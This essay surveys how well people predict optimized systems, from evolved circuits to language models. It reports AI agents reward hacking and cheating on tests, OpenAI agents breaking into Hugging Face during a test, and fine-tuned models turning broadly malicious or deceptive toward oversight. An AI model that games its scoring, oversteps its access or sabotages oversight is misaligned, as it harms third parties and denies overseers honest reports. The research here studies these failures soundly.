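In June 2026, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. A small invented example shows why the choice matters so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 30-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in three, cheats in four and fails in three. If *k* is 1, the possible results are:

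| Attempts with cheating | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 3 of 10 | 13 hours |
| Left out | 3 of 6 | 30 hours |
| Count as successes | 7 of 10 | 70 hours |

None of these is clearly right, because a model that cheats may or may not have been able to do the task honestly. METR did not consider its figures robust.

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

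When a language model cheats on tests, that doesn't show which account of language models is right. People cheat on exams and write about others who do, so the model could have learned to play a character who cheats. But reward training can also produce exploits without any human text, as it did with the boat and the hide-and-seek agents.

### Does later training add anything new?

The persona account is more likely to hold if later training mostly draws out the model's existing abilities and characters. Training can also produce new abilities, as when AlphaGo Zero learned to win at Go without imitating people. Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse a language model's existing characters because these already provide a flexible way to pursue goals, and because most later training rewards behaviour that a helpful person could plausibly show.

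They cite evidence on both sides. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggled to learn ciphers uncommon in their pre-training text. Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire new abilities. In an especially clear case of new learning, Dubiński and colleagues trained a language model to predict the outputs of a small network with random weights, a function that could not have appeared in its pre-training text. At first, only 3 of its 3,000 answers had the right format. After it had trained on 50,000 examples, its predictions accounted for 92% of the variation in the outputs. The model learned a narrow skill from worked examples, not a goal from reward, but the result shows that later training can do more than select from abilities a model already has.

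Marks and colleagues did not notice their account becoming less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded later training. They still think that much more of this training could produce goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from any persona. They consider this most plausible for tasks with little human behaviour to imitate, such as interpreting data from industrial sensors or directly operating hundreds of factories.

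## How well people predict what AI systems will do

Collections of surprising results can't show how often people predict AI systems correctly, because people don't submit stories about programs that behaved as expected. To measure this, researchers have to ask people to predict what a system will do before showing them what it did. Most such studies involve language models.

### Guessing one ability from another

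*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how seeing one of a language model's answers changes people's predictions about its other answers. Each respondent read a test question and estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer it correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

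For most random pairs of questions, nobody changed their estimate, so the team trained BERT, a small language model, to pick out pairs for which people probably would. BERT predicted revisions fairly well, which suggests that people generalize in consistent ways. It also predicted that people revise more often after seeing a wrong answer than after a right one.

Vafa and colleagues then compared BERT's version of human beliefs with the performance of eight real models. For each question, the score was

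score = *y* × *b* + α × (1 − *y*) × (1 − *b*)

Here *b* is the person's estimate, *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and α sets how heavily wrong answers count. An α of 1 describes a user who relies on a model when its chance of being right seems above 50%, and an α of 99 describes one who requires 99%. The researchers averaged the scores and divided the average by the maximum possible.

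| Model | User requires 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score at the lowest threshold and the worst at the highest. Vafa and colleagues conclude that stronger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. But GPT-4 and Alpaca differ by only 0.013 at the 99% threshold, based on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The score at that threshold depends almost entirely on how much people doubted a model on the questions it got wrong. Judging by the scores, people would have given either model a little over a 60% chance of getting those questions right. They were therefore about equally overconfident in both, after seeing a single answer from a model they could not identify.

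Respondents who saw a correct answer to an economics problem became more confident that the model would get a basic sum right, but Llama-2 got the sum wrong. Llama-2 also kept track of players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed on a nearly identical one.

A model with more abilities can serve its user worse if the user misjudges what it can do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who knows the first model's limits will ask it only for arithmetic and always get right answers. If the user assumes the second can do all three subjects and asks about each equally often, a third of its answers will be wrong.

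Developers have since replaced all eight models with stronger ones, but later research on other tasks found similar errors. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) summarizes work by Dreyfuss and Raux, who found that people expect a language model to struggle with tasks that humans find difficult. The paper also describes a study of management consultants, whose performance could suffer when they used GPT-4 for a task it did badly, although it did well on tasks that seemed similar.

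Asking a model what it can do is unreliable. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that the models tested overestimated their ability to solve tasks. They remained overconfident after repeated failures, although some, particularly Claude models, became much less so.

### Expecting human choices

Unlike test questions, decisions about how much money to risk or give away have no right answer, because they depend on a person's preferences. He and colleagues asked people to make choices about risk, delayed payments, sharing and strategy, then paid them a bonus for accurately predicting what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

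People also tended to predict whatever they would have chosen themselves. The researchers describe both tendencies with one formula:

predicted choice = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + *r* × *b*

Here *b* is the AI's choice minus the average human choice. A person with accurate beliefs has ρ = 0 and *r* = 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people would invest $50 of $100 on average and the AI would invest $80, so *b* is $30. Someone who would invest $70, with ρ = 0.4 and *r* = 0.2, predicts (0.4 × 70) + (0.6 × 50) + (0.2 × 30) = $64. The average prediction is $56, because differences between people cancel out but the underestimate of *b* doesn't.

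This is close to a direct test of the idea that people use themselves as a model, and the results support it. Subjects projected their own choices onto other people about as strongly as onto GPT-4o, but they predicted other people substantially more accurately. Self-projection therefore works better on humans, as Yudkowsky's argument implies. Subjects with more experience of AI were no more accurate. He and colleagues expect newer models may come closer to what people predict on average, but they think self-projection will be more persistent, because people with different preferences will still make different predictions about the same answer.

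An improvement in the AI can also leave such users worse off. In a simplified version of the researchers' model, a typical user loses *b*² by delegating a decision but expects to lose (*r* × *b*)². Suppose *r* is 0.5 and the user would lose 20 by deciding alone. If *b* is 10, the user expects to lose 25 by delegating and so decides alone. If developers reduce *b* to 8, the expected loss falls to 16 and the user delegates, but the actual loss is 64.

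### Training on insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment, which they had discovered by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They had fine-tuned GPT-4o, giving the finished model a little further training, on 6,000 programming tasks answered with insecure code. The fine-tuned model predictably wrote insecure code in over 80% of cases, but it also gave harmful answers about 20% of the time to questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none, according to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, a Spanish news report on the study. The fine-tuned model suggested that AI should enslave humans, and advised a user who was tired of her husband to consider hiring a killer. Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos* gives a harmful-answer rate of 50% for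 the newer GPT-4.1.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and added controls. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set made the model broadly misaligned, but training on secure code or on correct answers to the same kinds of question did not. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its first three suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than cartoonishly wrong advice.

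The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it gives a model much less information about how to respond than a written example does. The researchers suggest that rewards could still produce broad misalignment because the model already represented something like a malicious character. Some of the retrained models mentioned playing such a character in their reasoning, for example a "bad boy".

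The team then compared the activity of 2.1 million features inside GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They found ten that strongly controlled misalignment, including one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four other models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

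These results support the persona account of language models and suggest why people didn't foresee the effect. Researchers naturally described the training by its subject, insecure code, but someone who had thought about the character behind the code might have guessed the result. This explanation came after the discovery, however, and it isn't a reliable guide to when the effect will occur. For example, Wang and colleagues found that training models to cheat on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight without making the models broadly misaligned.

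Even harmless training data may have a similar effect. *Position* (2026) reports fine-tuning one model on aesthetic preferences and another on scatological ones. It classified as misaligned 54 of the first model's 918 coherent answers (5.88%) and 47 of the second's 1,039 (4.52%). An earlier experiment with insecure code and a different setup had found a rate of 4.01%. If these figures are right, a malicious character in the training data can't be the whole explanation.

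These rates depend heavily on how researchers count. In a common method, described in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), another language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Ten coherent answers would therefore give a misalignment rate of 0% if each scored 31 for alignment, but 100% if each scored 29. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that two models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways.

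The evidence on reversing the effect is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues needed only 200 harmless examples to suppress misalignment caused by training on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports an equally quick recovery in its own experiments, but attributes most of it to a difference in the length of the training answers. When the lengths were equalized, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

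### Forecasts made before training

Researchers have since tried to predict such effects from the training data alone. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. They then asked AI systems to predict whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would significantly increase a particular kind of misbehaviour. The study therefore doesn't show how well people would do.

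Leading language models did poorly when simply asked for a forecast. Given one case in which the misbehaviour had increased and one in which it hadn't, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would have ranked the pair correctly 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models asked to forecast their own behaviour after training would have ranked such pairs correctly 45% of the time.

A purpose-built method scored 80% at ranking cases. An AI system inspects the dataset and rates how coherently it encourages each kind of misbehaviour, and a simple statistical formula turns these ratings and some background rates into a probability. The formula relied almost entirely on the highest rating for any kind of misbehaviour. To predict whether flattering business advice would make a model deceptive, for instance, it was more useful to know how strongly the data encouraged misbehaviour in general than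 whether it contained deception. Language models didn't make good use of the information in the data unaided, but when the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the same ratings and rates, it ranked cases almost as well as the formula, scoring 79%.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on only about 1,000 examples, then measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. When they used the forecasts to remove suspicious training examples, the resulting models usually did better on these questions, but the benefit in longer conversations was unclear.

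Other evidence suggests that the outcome is partly predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards.

### Systematic and erratic errors

An error is easier to predict if a system makes it every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of language models' error is systematic and how much varies from one attempt to the next. They used a standard decomposition:

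error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the right one, and variance measures how much individual results scatter around their average. Suppose three programs have to stop a trolley at the zero mark.

| Where it stops | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always at 3 m | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| At 2 m or 4 m, equally often | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10% |
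| At −3 m or 3 m, equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |

After watching the first program once, an observer can predict exactly where it will stop next time. The third program is just as inaccurate as the first, but even after watching it a hundred times, an observer has only an even chance of guessing which side of the mark it will stop on.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually running each question at least 30 times. Variance accounted for a larger share of the error when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Models often reason longer on harder questions, so the team also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate but much less consistent.

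Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were equally consistent or less so, though the trend was noisy. A model can become more reliable overall even as variance makes up a larger share of its error. If bias² falls from 9 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, total error falls from 13 to 3 while variance's share rises from 31% to 67%.

The researchers conclude that advanced AI failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Their choice of tasks limits this conclusion. Measuring bias requires a known right answer, so they chose tasks with clear targets, and they believe the models' training objectives matched those targets reasonably well. When the objective itself is wrong, as it was for the boat in the lagoon, they acknowledge that systematic error could dominate as models improve.

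Repeated tests can show how often erratic errors happen, but not which attempt will fail. Averaging several attempts reduces these errors. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging *E* answers from o4-mini divided the variance by about *E* and left the bias unchanged. Averaging is rarely practical for actions that can't be undone. A systematic error can go unnoticed for years, as KataGo's weakness to rings did, but once people discover it, they can predict it and even cause it deliberately.

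Different models seem to share more of their mistakes as they improve, according to research that Hägele and colleagues cite. This makes one model's failures a better guide to another's, but it also makes models less useful for catching each other's mistakes.

### What people have predicted well

People have predicted the training error of language models with considerable success. As Hägele and colleagues summarize work from 2020 and 2022, the error generally follows a power law in the size of the model:

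error ∝ *N*^(−α)

Here *N* is the number of weights and α is a constant that researchers estimate from smaller models. If α were 0.1, a model with ten times as many weights would have 10^(−0.1) ≈ 0.79 times the error, and one with a hundred times as many would have 0.63 times the error. Developers can use such a curve to estimate the error of a large model before paying to train it.

A scaling curve predicts a model's average error over an enormous amount of text, not what the model will do with a particular request. In one of Hägele and colleagues' experiments, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Their training error followed a clear power law as the networks grew. When the networks chose a whole series of steps themselves, bias fell much faster than variance as size increased, which the training curve alone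 would not have shown.

Warnings about reward hacking correctly predicted a general kind of behaviour, but not the details. OpenAI presented its boat-racing agent in 2016 as an example of a general problem with reward functions, and agents trained ten years later still exploit the way researchers score them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* (2026) attributes the break-in at Hugging Face to models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Someone who had read about the boat could have predicted that kind of behaviour, but could not have worked out which company the agents would attack or how. In the case of emergent misalignment, people apparently did not predict even the general kind of behaviour.

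People can sometimes predict how often a known kind of behaviour will occur, even without predicting individual cases. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested models in simulated everyday use and counted how often they misbehaved. This gave informative estimates of misbehaviour after release, which were more accurate than estimates from real conversations chosen because they were likely to cause trouble. The team could also review the simulated answers for new problems.

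Forecasting how capable AI systems will become is separate from predicting what they will do, because someone can correctly predict a system's test score without knowing how the system will reach it. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys AI specialists and people with strong forecasting records. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports a late 2025 survey about a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% soon after the survey closed, and FRI concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved only five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had solved three between them.

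## What the cases share and where they differ

In every case so far, the score depended on the result and not on the method used to reach it. A gene spreads if it leaves more copies, and Thompson's circuits scored well if their output differed between two tones, whatever mechanism produced the difference. The cases differ in how much human knowledge the search began with and in how well people later understood what it had found.

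| Case | Optimizer | What the score measured | Human knowledge at the start | What surprised people | Understood later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | Natural selection | Copies of a gene in the next generation | None | Predators don't hold back to spare their prey | Yes |
| Tone detector | Evolutionary algorithm | Voltage difference between two tones | A chip, but no circuit designs | It kept time without a clock, and unconnected cells mattered | Mostly |
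| Evolved radio | Evolutionary algorithm | Strength, frequency and steadiness of a signal | Ten transistors, but no circuit designs | It picked up waves from nearby computers | Yes |
| Photon experiments | Random assembly that reused good parts | Structure of the entanglement | Rules for each piece of equipment | Ten dimensions instead of nine | Yes, within days |
| Sims's creatures | Evolutionary algorithm | Average speed | Simulated physics | They fell over instead of walking | Yes, on sight |
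| CoastRunners boat | Reinforcement learning | Points in the game | The game itself | It circled in a lagoon | Yes, on sight |
| AlphaGo | Gradient descent, reinforcement learning and tree search | Matching human moves, then winning | Millions of human moves | Move 37 | Largely |
| KataGo | Reinforcement learning and tree search | Mainly winning | The rules and little else | It lost to rings that amateurs can avoid | Partly |
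| Addition network | Gradient descent | Error on sums | Correct answers | It added by combining angles | Yes, in detail |
| Language models | Gradient descent, then training for reward | Predicting text, then ratings and test results | An enormous amount of human writing | Insecure code made a model broadly malicious | Partly |

A solution can be surprising without being hard to understand. Sims had not expected his creatures to fall over, but anyone who watched them could see how they gained speed. The addition network's answers surprised nobody, but its method took a lot of effort to work out. Starting with more human knowledge did not reliably prevent surprises either. Krenn had written every rule that his program used, and it still produced surprising results.

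### Where the strangeness comes from

Some solutions look strange because they break a rule that nobody wrote down. Sims's creatures, the boat, the tokamak controller and the 20-metre lens are all examples. Lehman and colleagues describe another, in which Marc Schoenauer used an evolutionary algorithm to infer the layout of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. He scored each layout by a standard criterion from geology, and the search found some with very high scores. An expert immediately rejected them as chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, which broke a rule the expert knew but had never needed to state.

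The designers of the tone detector and the radio did not know about the effect in advance. Software has hidden effects too. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved programs to control the cable that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier, and penalized them for straining the aircraft and pilot. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force too large for the simulator to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no strain. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained inside a neural network's simulation of the video game Doom. It learned to move in a way that made the monsters' fireballs vanish, which worked only in the simulation.

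Libratus's huge bets and Diplodocus's abandoned homeland came from maximizing an average without a margin of safety. But a search can produce such a margin if it helps candidates survive. Researchers who evolved computer programs in the 1990s found that the programs filled up with code that did nothing. Suppose a program has 20 working instructions and each mutation changes one instruction at random. Without useless code, every mutation hits a working instruction, but with 180 useless instructions added, only 10% do. Programs with more useless code were therefore more likely to have undamaged offspring. They weren't better at their task, and eventually they became so long that the search became very slow.

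The tone detector and the addition network are also hard to understand because they were not scored on readability. Researchers can make designs easier to understand by searching over readable programs instead. In FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, a language model writes and modifies short programs. The researchers used it to look for large sets of points in a grid with no three on a line. They read one of its best programs and noticed that it treated positions four apart in the same way. They limited the search to sets with that symmetry and soon found much larger ones, which led to the biggest improvement in the known lower bound in 20 years. Readable programs did not prevent reward hacking, however. One FunSearch program found where the computer stored the correct answer and changed that answer to one that was easier to match.

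A different history of learning can leave other traces. KataGo learned from games against itself, in which rings probably almost never came up. One of Krcah's simulated swimmers had a tiny, useless fin on its back. The fin began as a large block, added at random early in the creature's evolution. Mutations in his system could shrink or move a body part but never delete it, so evolution shrank the block to the smallest allowed size and moved it to where it did the least harm. Someone who knows the creature's ancestry and the rules for mutation can easily explain the fin.

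### Learning agents that found tit-for-tat

Searches also find solutions that people already know, such as tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each loses 1 point if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player loses nothing and the other loses 3. In a single round, defecting is better whatever the other player does. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, so defecting against it brings retaliation.

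Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained pairs of agents to play this game indefinitely. Each agent remembered only the previous round, so five probabilities described it completely: its chance of cooperating at the start and after each of the four possible outcomes. An ordinary learning agent treats its opponent as fixed and adjusts its own probabilities, θ₁, to raise its expected return:

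*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂)

Here θ₂ stands for the opponent's probabilities. The researchers' method, LOLA, takes into account that the opponent is learning too. A LOLA agent raises

*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the step that the opponent would take next to improve its own return. That step depends on θ₁, so an agent can benefit by behaving in a way that makes cooperation pay for its opponent.

The researchers also tested the agents on matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Its only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, is for both to play heads half the time. The table shows results from 50 training runs in which agents either calculated their expected returns exactly or estimated them from play.

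| Agents | Tit-for-tat | Average points per round of the dilemma | Equilibrium in matching pennies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, exact | 20.8% | −1.98 | 0% |
| LOLA, exact | 81.0% | −1.06 | 98.8% |
| Ordinary, estimated | 20.0% | −1.98 | 13.2% |
| LOLA, estimated | 66.4% | −1.17 | 93.2% |

The average of −1.98 shows that the ordinary agents defected almost all the time, even though some of their behaviour counted as tit-for-tat.

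The repeated dilemma has infinitely many equilibria, including constant defection, so the game itself did not force the agents to find tit-for-tat. The learning rule made the difference, as *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) also concludes. The agents' short memory probably helped, because tit-for-tat requires remembering only one round. Matching pennies has only one equilibrium, but ordinary agents usually failed to settle on it, so the game didn't determine the outcome there either. *COLA* (2022) points out a flaw in LOLA, which is that each agent assumes its opponent is an ordinary learner even when both use LOLA.

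M-FOS, a later method from some of the same researchers, found extortion strategies, which let a player hold an opponent to an unequal split of the gains. Theorists had described these strategies only about ten years earlier, and Dharna and colleagues remark that with slightly different timing, a machine could have discovered them first. Whether a strategy counts as evidence that optimizers are strange or that they converge on human ideas can therefore depend on who published it first.

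### Resemblances to living things

In 1990 the ecologist Tom Ray set up Tierra, a computer world of self-replicating programs. He expected to spend years adjusting it before anything interesting happened, but parasites evolved the first time it ran without crashing. They had lost the code for copying themselves and used their neighbours' code instead, so they were shorter and took less processing time to copy. Other programs then evolved immunity, and some took processing time from the parasites. Ray had not planned any of this, although his system made it possible by letting programs run each other's code.

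Nick Cheney's soft robots evolved gaits like an inchworm's crawl and a horse's gallop, using opposing muscles and stiff, bone-like supports. This convergence with animals is weaker than it sounds, because Cheney's team had supplied two materials that contracted in opposition, as well as a stiff one and a soft one, and evolution only had to arrange them.

Avida is another world of self-replicating programs, and its developers had not planned for programs to double their length. The original program copied itself one instruction at a time, checking after each one whether it had reached the end. In some descendants, a mutation added a second copying step before the check. A program with 51 instructions would then check after copying 50 instructions and again after 52, missing the end at 51, and would not stop until it had copied 102 instructions, or two complete genomes. Living things sometimes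 duplicate their whole genomes too, but through a different mechanism.

### When a problem has few good answers

Convergence is easiest to explain when something rules out the alternatives. In microbes, genome size is roughly proportional to the inverse of the mutation rate, a pattern called Drake's rule. If each unit of a genome changes with probability *u* when it is copied, the chance of copying all *L* units correctly is

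(1 − *u*)^*L*

If the mutation rate per unit, *u*, is 1 in 1,000, a genome of 1,000 units has a 37% chance of being copied exactly, and one of 5,000 units has a 0.7% chance. If the mutation rate is ten times lower, a genome ten times longer has the same 37% chance. This applies to any working code that replicates with errors, whether it consists of DNA or numbers in a computer. Carole Knibbe and Guillaume Beslon's simulation, Aevol, reproduced Drake's rule although nobody had designed it to. It also showed the same pattern in the noncoding parts of the genome, which no theory had predicted.

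A score can specify the right output exactly and still allow many methods. Richard Lenski and colleagues rewarded programs in Avida for computing whether two numbers were equal. About half the populations evolved this ability, each in a different way, using between 17 and 43 instructions. Networks trained on modular addition also reach the same answers by different methods. Some of the Avida populations evolved the ability through mutations that were harmful at first, two of which halved fitness. This qualifies the earlier claim that evolution can't go through a loss to reach a later gain. Selection doesn't favor a mutation for its later benefits, but a harmful one sometimes survives long enough for another to build on it.

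Two searches may also agree because one solution is easy to reach, even if many others are just as good. If a search finds solution *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, two independent runs find the same solution with probability Σ*p*ᵢ². With ten equally likely solutions, this is 10%. If one solution has a probability of 90% and ten others have 1% each, it is 81%. Spinning was easy to reach for Watson and Ficici's robots. A person who starts from textbook designs has different probabilities of finding each solution, so agreement between two runs of a program doesn't mean that a person would find the same one.

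People are also poor at judging how many good solutions are left to find. The system with the 20-metre lens was impractical, but it beat designs that experts had judged probably optimal. Professional designers told Peter Bentley that a computer could not invent even a table. His program evolved several that worked, including the familiar four-legged kind and one with a small, heavy base.

### What collections of anecdotes leave out

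Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution, and Dharna and colleagues call unexpected behaviour commonplace in modern AI. But nobody counted the ordinary results, so the rate of surprises is unknown. If the 90 accounts submitted for the earlier collection came from 900 projects, one project in ten produced a story worth sending in, but if they came from 90,000, the rate was only one in a thousand.

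Other biases make surprises look rarer than they are. Researchers leave failed versions out of their papers, and they may not recognize that a surprise is important. Knibbe thought Aevol's result was trivial until she happened to mention it to another scientist, Laurent Duret. Hindsight bias also makes surprises seem more predictable to readers than they were.

Lehman and colleagues think experimenters are good judges of their own surprise, but few of the experimenters wrote down a prediction that could be checked later. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often results surprise them, and observe that experienced researchers develop better intuitions but are still sometimes surprised. The same result may therefore surprise a newcomer but not a specialist, so a survey would have to record each respondent's experience.

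### Measured rates of reward hacking

Measured rates at which language models exploit loopholes vary widely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, rates ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Judges classified 57.1% of all final solutions as reward hacking, but the rate was 16.3% in one family of tasks and 82.5% in another. A prompt that stressed valid methods lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points.

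The 0% for Opus 4.5 and the 76.1% for Opus 4.6 come from benchmarks with different tasks and shortcuts, so the jump is not evidence that the newer model cheats more. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such tests, advises against combining their results into one rate. It recommends that researchers report what they counted, whether the model could see the tests, how many independent runs they made, how they identified an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole.

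The measured rate of cheating depends heavily on the mix of tasks. *EvilGenie* (2025) found far more reward hacking on nine ambiguous programming problems than on 145 clear ones. If a model cheated on 50% of ambiguous problems and 2% of clear ones, its overall rate would be 4.8% on that set, but 26% on a set with equal numbers of each. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight models three times each on 20 tasks and found no attempts to cheat on two of them, and generally more attempts on harder tasks. What counts as cheating can also be debatable. On one task, the paper's method flagged every model for inspecting the system's build configuration, but the task was to repair a failed build, which required looking there.

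Repeated attempts may not be independent either. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row. They had a memory of earlier games and could find a hidden copy of the solution. Those that had used the hidden solution once were much more likely to use it again. A model that remembers where the answer is has an obvious reason to look there again, although the paper calls hacking "addictive".

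None of these figures measures how often a system's behavior surprised people. The researchers put loopholes in their tasks because they expected some models to use them. Studies of people's predictions come closer, but they can't show how often circuits, simulated creatures or Go programs surprised people.

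## Whether the lesson carries over to the first general AI systems

The claim that people will misjudge the first general AI systems rests on comparing those systems with the products of earlier optimization processes. The comparison with natural selection has caused the most argument. In *The Standard Analogy*, an essay written as a dialogue, a pessimist defends it on the usual grounds that evolution is the only known case of an outer search producing a general intelligence.

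### What contraception is supposed to show

Natural selection gave people a desire for sex because sex led to children, and people now use contraception to have sex without having children. *Thou Art Godshatter* explains how this came about. Long before any animal could reason about distant consequences, selection had equipped brains with rewards for behavior that tended to lead to descendants. An ape eats fruit in autumn because it tastes good, and doesn't need to know that the sugar becomes fat that will keep it alive in winter. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the same rewards. Selection couldn't replace all these desires with a single desire for descendants, because that would have required rebuilding the brain, which is too large a change for selection to make at once.

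Suppose, with invented numbers, that every 200 acts of sex lead to one birth on average. A couple who have sex 60 times a year can expect 0.3 births, and a couple with a stronger drive who have sex 120 times can expect 0.6. If both use contraception that prevents 98% of pregnancies, the figures fall to 0.006 and 0.012. Their desire is as strong as before but now leads to very few births, so it was a good proxy for reproduction only while people couldn't separate sex from having children.

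Yudkowsky and Soares restated this argument in "You Don't Get What You Train For", a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes the evolutionary comparison as a warning against expecting that repeatedly selecting for friendly responses will produce a friendly AI. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a taste for sugar and fat led people to eat healthily until they invented fast food and Oreos. New technology turned a small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them into a large one. He expects the helpfulness of today's AI systems to break down in a similar way. In his review *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases the conclusion as a claim that knowing how a mind was trained is little help in predicting what it will want in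 other circumstances.

An obvious objection is that many people still want children. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *A lot of people want kids*, part of the book's online supplement, that people care about family and love, and perhaps about passing on some of their traits, but not about their genes specifically. They expect that people would exchange their DNA for something that gave them longer and healthier lives if they could. An AI that cared about friendliness in this indirect way might eventually find a substitute for it, much as people found birth control. Contraception is better evidence than the DNA exchange, which is only a guess about what people would choose in the future.

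### Evolution did not train anyone's brain directly

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5% in 2023, thinks the comparison with evolution matches the wrong things. Evolution changes the genome, which sets up how a brain learns, so the genome's closest equivalent in AI is the training program. A network's weights correspond to the connections a brain forms during its life. Evolution doesn't copy those connections into the next generation, so each child starts learning again in whatever surroundings it is born into.

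On this view, ancient and modern people are like two networks trained by the same program on different data, so it isn't surprising that they want different things. The worry about AI concerns a single network that behaves well in training and then meets new situations. Pope argues that differences between generations of people provide very little evidence about that case.

Pope also points out that selection could not make people want genetic fitness, because their ancestors had no concept of it. Language models, by contrast, learn concepts such as honesty during training. He says people learn to want ice cream because eating it activates their reward circuits, an explanation that doesn't rely on evolution's goals. For AI, he advises against rewarding systems for bad actions. He admits that this can be difficult, especially when the reward comes from another network whose exact behaviour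 nobody knows. Designers can reward the wrong action even with a simple score, as happened with the boat in the lagoon.

Pope's account fits ice cream better than contraception. When the pill went on sale in 1960, many of the women who began taking it had grown up without it, so their brains were already trained when they met the new option. But nothing in their lives had rewarded them for genetic fitness as such. Their behaviour departed from what selection favours but not from what their own learning had reinforced. For a trained network, a departure from what its own training had reinforced would matter most.

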